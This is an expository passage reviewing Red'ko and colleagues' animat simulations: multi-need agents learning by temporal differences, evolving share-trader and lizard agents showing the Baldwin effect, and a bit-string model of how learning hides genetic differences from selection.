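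The researchers also tested a single Model and Critic on share prices. Agents often traded well despite badly wrong predictions, which fits poorly with a design that treats large prediction errors as a sign of trouble. In *Adaptive behaviour models* (2008), Red'ko still described the Animat Brain as a project.

### Animats with food, safety and reproduction to think about

Red'ko's group later simulated animats with several needs, but with much simpler control systems than the Animat Brain. The agents follow rules of the form "in situation S, do action A". Each rule has a weight, and the agent usually follows the highest-weighted rule for its current situation. Learning adjusts the weights using a version of the temporal-difference formula, in which the reward is the change in the agent's energy.

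*Models of Cognitive Evolution*, a conference paper from 2010, begins with a single agent on a grid of 100 cells, 50 of which contain food. The agent can see whether there is food in its own cell and in the cells ahead, to the left and to the right. That gives 16 possible situations and, with five actions, 80 possible rules. After learning, the agent mainly used 16 of them. It ate food in its own cell, moved or turned towards food nearby, and went forward when it saw none. These rules produced chains such as turning, moving and eating. The agent chose each action from what it saw at that moment, without planning the chain.

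Another model in the paper adds danger and reproduction. A population lives in two cells, one safe and one dangerous, which swap roles every 100 steps. An agent in the dangerous cell loses 10 units of energy a step. Eating provides 10 units, and every action uses 0.01 units. An agent detects only whether there is plenty of food, whether its own energy is above a threshold, and whether its cell is safe. It can rest, eat, divide or move to the other cell.

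The researchers ran the model with learning alone, with evolution alone and with both. Learning took about 5,000 steps to reach stable behaviour, and evolution about 100,000. The table shows the approximate share of agents that performed each action.

| Action | Learning alone: usually | Just after a swap | Evolution alone: usually | Just after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 70% | 30% | 55% | Slightly less |
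| Rest | 25% | 5% | 5% | Slightly less |
| Divide | 3% | Little change | 40% | 5% |
| Move | 5% | 60% | Almost 0% | 40% |

Both the learning and the evolving populations came to flee, but the evolving agents divided far more often because evolution favours agents that leave descendants. The learning agents divided 3% of the time, barely more than the 2.5% expected from their choosing one of four actions at random 10% of the time. The researchers described reproduction as a need, but dividing brought the agents no energy, so the learning agents had no reason to learn it. When the researchers combined learning with evolution, the agents behaved much like those that only learned.

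Koval' and Red'ko (2012), in *The behavior of model organisms that have natural needs and motivations*, corrected this by rewarding agents for satisfying whichever need was most pressing. Each agent lives in its own cell with a predator that switches between active and inactive every ten steps. An active predator takes 100 units of energy from the agent each step. Defending itself protects the agent for that step and the next.

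The other actions are resting, searching for food, eating, preparing to reproduce and reproducing. Eating provides 150 units of energy, but only if the agent searched on the previous step. The agent can reproduce only straight after preparing and with more than 1,000 units. The parent gives the child a quarter of its energy. The child also inherits the parent's rule weights, including what the parent has learned.

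The agent keeps a score for each need, with a threshold of 25:

- The food score is the agent's energy multiplied by 0.005, so it reaches the threshold at 5,000 units.
- The safety score rises by 1 when the agent defends itself and falls by 1 when it does anything else.
- The reproduction score rises by 50 at a birth, stays the same during preparation and falls by 1 with any other action.

A motivation is present when its score is below the threshold. If several are present, food takes priority over safety, and safety over reproduction. The motivation with the highest priority is the leading one, and the change in its score is the agent's reward. Each situation is defined by the leading motivation, the agent's last action and whether the predator is active. There are 48 situations, and pairing each with the six possible actions gives 288 rules.

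Koval' and Red'ko also tested the order of priorities by letting it mutate. After 500,000 steps, or about 360 generations, 91 of 98 agents ranked food first, then safety, then reproduction. The other seven put reproduction before safety. This result somewhat supports the chosen order, but agents that share ancestors inherit the same ranking, so the 91 agents are not independent evidence.

To look for chains of actions, Koval' and Red'ko recorded 2,000 actions of an agent and counted every sequence of four. By chance, any given sequence would appear about 1.5 times. Eight sequences appeared more than ten times, and they formed four patterns:

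- searching and eating in turn;
- resting and defending in turn;
- defending, searching and eating, over and over;
- preparing, reproducing, defending and then searching.

Koval' and Red'ko interpret the repeated defend–search–eat pattern as indecision, with the agent wavering between food and safety. Judging by their own numbers, though, the agent seems to have learned a good solution, which would make the result more impressive than they thought. While the predator is active, alternating between searching and eating loses 60 units every two steps, because two attacks outweigh the meal. Alternating between resting and defending loses 11. Defending, searching and eating gains 30 units every three steps, because the defence also covers the search and leaves only the meal exposed. This makes it the best of the three patterns for a hungry agent.

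The agents also settled into a cycle of about 40 steps in which they built up energy, then attended to safety while keeping their energy up, and then reproduced. The settings account for much of this cycle. A birth adds 50 to the reproduction score and almost every later step subtracts 1, so the need to reproduce should return after roughly 50 steps.

Koval' and Red'ko chose the energy settings so that the agents would behave naturally enough, which weakens their conclusion that the motivations ensure natural behaviour. They also left out runs in which the population died before it learned to survive.

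These simulations implement only a small part of the Animat Brain. The agents have several needs, can switch between them, and can learn chains of actions by a temporal-difference rule. But they have no Model, so they can't compare an expected result with the real one. They also lack a long-term store of skills, a coarse search after a surprise, and functional systems that send each other commands and reports. The priorities differ too, as danger could interrupt the search for food in the 2004 design, while food came first in 2012.

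Koval' and Red'ko point to a model by Butz, Shirinov and Reif (2010) that adds a need to explore. Its animat can explore a maze first and use what it has learned later, when it needs food. The 2012 agents could not do this because their rules recorded which action to take but not its result.

### Anokhin's theory in recent AI work

Other Russian researchers have tried to build AI based on Anokhin's theory. Vityaev and Demin, who built the animat that uses inductive logic, used the theory to design a control system with a hierarchy of functional systems in *Cognitive architecture based on the functional systems theory* (2018). *Brain Principles Programming* (2022) separates planning from carrying out the plan. Planning forms an image of the desired future, and the acceptor checks intermediate and final results as the plan is carried out.

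The most recent attempt is by Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*. They include the acceptor's signal, which confirms whether an expectation came true, among the variables that describe the agent's state. They also make predictability a need, so the agent gets more reward when events match its expectations. In the 2004 design, the comparison between expectation and result has no direct role in the reward.

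Kolonin and Krykov tried a minimal version on a game of ping-pong against a wall. Agents that gave equal weight to gaining rewards and avoiding punishments learned more slowly, and in some set-ups never learned to play, because punishment made them less likely to try new strategies. Agents that gave more weight to rewards learned in every set-up. The program also measured novelty and predictability, but the researchers varied only the weights on reward and punishment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the part they took from Anokhin helps an agent learn.

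## Self-learning agents that also evolve

The designers of the Animat Brain tested a single Model and Critic before building anything larger. In *A model of evolution and learning*, Red'ko, Mosalov and Prokhorov (2005) gave these two networks to simulated share traders. The traders learned during their lives and evolved over generations, so the researchers could study how learning and evolution affect each other. Red'ko's 2007 article describes the model and its results in detail.

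### A trader as a simple organism

An agent keeps all its capital either in cash or in shares, and chooses again at every step. Its Model takes the last ten price changes and forecasts the next one. Its Critic then estimates the value of holding shares and the value of holding cash, assuming the forecast comes true. The agent usually picks the option with the higher value, but 5% of the time it picks the other one.

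The reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of the agent's capital:

r = log[1 + u × ΔX/X]

X is the share price, ΔX is its change over the step, and u is 1 if the agent holds shares and 0 if it holds cash. If the price rises by 2%, a shareholder earns log 1.02, or about 0.0198, and a cash holder earns log 1, or 0. If the price falls by 2%, the shareholder loses about 0.0202 and the cash holder again earns 0. Because the rewards are logarithms, their sum is the logarithm of the factor by which the agent's capital has grown. Agents pay no trading fee, so they can switch between shares and cash as often as they like.

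Red'ko writes that shares are only a convenient example and that an organism facing a changing temperature would do just as well. *Simulation of evolution of autonomous adaptive agents* (Mosalov, Red'ko and Prokhorov, 2008) compares the traders' tactics with the way simple animals search. By 2010 the trader seemed "too far from biology", according to *Models of Cognitive Evolution*, and a simulated lizard replaced it. At each step the lizard chooses between a stone, whose temperature rises and falls, and a burrow, which stays close to a fixed temperature T0. Its reward is proportional to the temperature of the chosen place minus T0.

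The stone is like shares, since it can bring a gain or a loss, and the burrow is like cash. Both the lizard and the trader have to predict one fluctuating number and decide whether to expose themselves to it. The lizard isn't much more lifelike than the trader, though. The paper calls T0 the best body temperature, but the reward keeps rising above it, so a lizard earns even more reward on a very hot stone, where it ought to overheat.

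### Two sets of weights

Each agent has 140 weights, 110 in the Model and 30 in the Critic, and the program stores two copies of them. The first, the genome, stays fixed for the agent's life. The working copy starts out identical to it and changes at every step as the agent learns, by the same rules as in the 2004 design.

At the end of each generation, the agent with the most capital becomes the only parent of the next. Its children inherit its birth weights with small random mutations, but nothing it learned.

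In the main experiments, a population had ten agents, a life lasted 200 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The price followed a sine wave, rising from 1 to 2 and falling back every 20 steps. They compared agents that both evolved and learned, agents that only evolved (with weights fixed for life, as in the grass world), and a single agent that only learned. That agent ran for 2,500 periods of 200 steps, keeping its learned weights from one period to the next, but they reset its capital at the start of each period.

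### How well the traders did

Evolution alone and evolution with learning both reached a total reward of 6.5 per life, but evolution with learning took fewer generations. Learning alone levelled off at 5.4.

The price doubles ten times in 200 steps, so a trader with perfect foresight would earn 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. For comparison, the table also includes the results of two simple strategies, calculated from the same price curve.

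| Strategy | Total reward in 200 steps | Equivalent growth in capital |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight (calculated) | 6.9 | 1,024 times |
| Hold shares whenever the price has just risen (calculated) | 6.6 | 710 times |
| Evolution, with or without learning | 6.5 | 670 times |
| Learning alone | 5.4 | 220 times |
| Always hold shares (calculated) | 0 | None |

The second strategy uses no neural network. It is one step late at every turning point, which costs very little because the price hardly moves there. It does as well as the evolved agents, so their score on the sine wave is not evidence that they needed much foresight.

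The agent that only learned kept its shares when the price fell slightly and sold them only when it fell steeply, which is enough to explain its lower score. Each fall lasts ten steps and is gentlest at the beginning and the end. A trader that kept its shares through the first two and last two steps of every fall, and otherwise traded perfectly, would earn about 5.5.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to learning. The researchers reported the best of ten agents for the evolving populations, but had only one agent for learning alone. The evolving populations also had ten agents trying out different weights at once. A fairer test would run ten separate learners and report the best, or report the average agent in every case. The best of ten learners might well score above 5.4, but if all ten tend to hold on through small falls, the gap would not close completely.

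The learning method also seems badly suited to this task. Like the 2004 design, it ignores the reward earned on the way to the next situation, and here that reward is the only thing the choice affects. Switching is free, so after the next step a shareholder and a cash holder have the same opportunities. A perfectly accurate Critic would therefore value both options equally, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The learner did much better than chance, presumably because its Critic was inaccurate in a helpful way, or because the agent's current holding gave some clue to where the price was in its cycle. Evolution doesn't have this problem, because it can keep any Critic that happens to favour the right option.

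### Skills that become inborn

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the Baldwin effect in 1896. In the first stage, animals that can learn a useful skill survive better and spread through the population. But learning takes time and energy, so animals that need less of it have an advantage. In the second stage, called genetic assimilation, mutation and selection gradually make the skill inborn.

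Red'ko and his colleagues saw this pattern when they lengthened the traders' lives to 1,000 steps or more. In the run that the 2007 article presents, the best agents of the first two generations made no substantial gains for the first 100 to 300 steps. After that their capital grew quickly, because they had learned a good strategy. Later generations started gaining sooner. By the fifth, the best agent traded well from birth, and learning barely improved its strategy.

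Agents can't inherit learned weights in this program, though it may look as if they do. Learning affects evolution only by helping to decide which agent becomes the parent. Suppose two agents both learn to earn 6.5 per 200 steps, but one needs 300 steps to learn this and the other needs 100. Over 1,000 steps, the slower agent earns about 23 and the faster one about 29. The faster agent becomes the parent, and its children start from the birth weights that made it quick to learn. Some mutations bring those weights closer to a good strategy, and selection keeps them, so after enough rounds the agents have little left to learn.

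The lizards showed the same effect. Their early generations needed 200 to 400 steps to learn, and the skill became inborn within three to five generations. Red'ko remarked that Darwinian evolution can therefore have some features of Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on acquired traits. Learning and evolution together also did better than either alone.

Switching off learning in newborn agents of the fifth generation would directly test whether their trading skill is inborn. The growth curves suggest that they would still trade well, but an agent that learned within a few steps would produce almost the same curve.

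The result's meaning for real animals is less clear. Downing, in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, calls the effect a "very plausible, but unproven" theory in biology, and considers its second stage difficult to reconcile with control by neural networks. Red'ko's agents avoid much of the difficulty because their genome is a list of starting weights, and mutation can make any change to the weights that learning can. Animals don't have a separate gene for the strength of each connection in the brain, so evolution may have no easy way to reproduce what an animal has learned. Red'ko's traders also met two conditions that he notes make assimilation easier: a close correspondence between genes and traits, and a stable environment.

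### Wrong forecasts, right decisions

The most surprising result was that agents traded almost optimally on a second, partly random price series despite forecasting it badly. In a population that evolved without learning, the Model's forecasts followed the shape of the real price changes but were about 25 times too large. In a population that also learned, some forecasts had the wrong sign. Red'ko headed this part of his article "Practice is not the criterion of truth", reversing a well-known Marxist maxim.

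Errors in the Model and the Critic can cancel out. Suppose the price is about to rise by 0.004 and the Model forecasts a fall of 0.1. If the Critic assigns a higher value to shares than to cash whenever the forecast is negative, the agent correctly buys shares. The size of the forecast error hardly matters, because the agent can only choose between all shares and all cash.

Red'ko thinks the exaggeration may even have helped. Real price changes were only about 0.001, while the Critic's other input, the choice between cash and shares, was 0 or 1. An accurate forecast might have been too small beside that input to affect the Critic's comparison.

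Red'ko gives two reasons why learning did not correct the forecasts. The agents lived for only 200 steps, so most of the change in their weights came from mutation. Evolution also had a much easier task. It only had to find weights that led to the right one of two actions, whereas learning had to forecast the next situation, estimate its value and gradually improve those estimates. Selection acted on the agents' profits, and accurate forecasts brought no extra profit. He thinks evolution to some extent suppressed the more complicated learning mechanism, although learning still sped up the search.

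The random prices also made good decisions fairly easy, because nine-tenths of their trend carried over from each step to the next. By a rough calculation from the formula, two successive price changes had the same sign about 85% of the time. A Model could therefore guide good trades by outputting a magnified copy of the last change, or a sign-reversed copy if the Critic had adapted to the reversal.

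In such agents, only the Critic uses the Model's output, which is a forecast only because the researchers call it one. Selection would probably favour more accurate forecasts if agents used them for more than one purpose. For example, if agents chose what fraction of their capital to invest, the size of the expected change would matter. Several functional systems could also share one Model, so that a distortion that helped one Critic would cause errors in another.

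In the Animat Brain, forecasts 25 times too large could set off the coarse search at almost every step, even in a successful agent. Red'ko concluded that the project should choose its basic model of a functional system with some caution and consider alternatives. He mentioned the 2006 version, which drew on Donald Hebb's idea of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that become linked when they are active together. But he added that all the parts of an animat's control system have to work together, which seriously limits the possible designs.

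### When learning gets in the way

Red'ko found it hard to see exactly how learning had helped the traders evolve, because the mechanism was "hidden" in the many changing weights of their neural networks. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (Red'ko, 2014) therefore replaces the networks with strings of 100 zeros and ones. The model, which he had already published in Russian in 2012, builds on a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that showed learning can guide evolution.

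There are 100 organisms, and each is born with a string of symbols. A fixed target string represents perfect adaptation. A random string has about 50 wrong symbols. Each organism has two chances to learn. Each time, it draws a new value for every symbol at random and keeps the value if it matches the target. This corrects about half of the errors each time, so 50 become 25 and then about 12.5. An organism's chance of leaving offspring depends on its fitness, calculated from the number of errors left after learning:

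fitness = e^(−errors) + 0.000001

The small constant represents random influences from the environment. Offspring inherit the string their parent was born with, plus mutations.

Without learning, the population made no progress. With 50 errors, the first term is about 10⁻²², far smaller than the constant, so better organisms had almost no selective advantage over worse ones. After learning, about 12.5 errors are left and the first term is about 0.000004, so differences between organisms start to affect selection. The organisms that do best after learning tend to be those born closer to the target, so the inherited strings improve too.

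However, whether evolution fails completely without learning depends on how the program selects parents. When Red'ko had the program rank the organisms exactly by fitness and keep the better half, evolution alone found the target in about 100 generations. He considers random selection more natural, since tiny differences in fitness don't exactly determine which organisms reproduce in nature.

Strong learning later stopped the inherited strings from improving. About 6.2 errors remained, because organisms could correct most of them during their lives. This is the hiding effect, in which learning conceals genetic differences from selection. Each inherited error reduces expected fitness by about 63% without learning, but by only about 16% if the organism has two chances to correct it. When Red'ko halved the probability of redrawing each symbol, evolution was slower but left only about 1.4 errors.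 When he switched learning off after 1,000 generations, the number fell to about 0.8.

Red'ko also penalised learning by reducing an organism's fitness for every symbol it changed. This "learning load" greatly accelerated evolution, and the population reached about 0.8 errors within 200 generations. Red'ko explains that selection then favours organisms that need to learn little.

Red'ko's settings make the effect less surprising. Correcting an error multiplies fitness by e, and the penalty for the change divides it by e. Apart from the small constant, fitness then depends only on how many errors the organism had at birth, as if it had never learned. Red'ko noticed that the resulting curve almost coincides with one for evolution alone without the constant, and this cancellation explains why. So the learning load speeds up evolution here mostly by removing the hiding effect.

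For comparison, Red'ko simulated true Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive the corrected string. The population then approached the target within a few generations. The traders' and lizards' skills had become inborn almost as quickly without the inheritance of anything learned, but their problem was much simpler, with only two actions to choose from.

The string model makes learning much easier, because an organism finds out separately whether each symbol is right, whereas a trader only finds out how much it has earned. The model also has only one best string, so learning and evolution always move organisms toward the same string. Red'ko (2020), in *Modeling the effects of interaction between learning and evolution*, instead used a fitness function with many peaks. Genetic assimilation, the hiding effect and the effect of the learning load all appeared in that model too.
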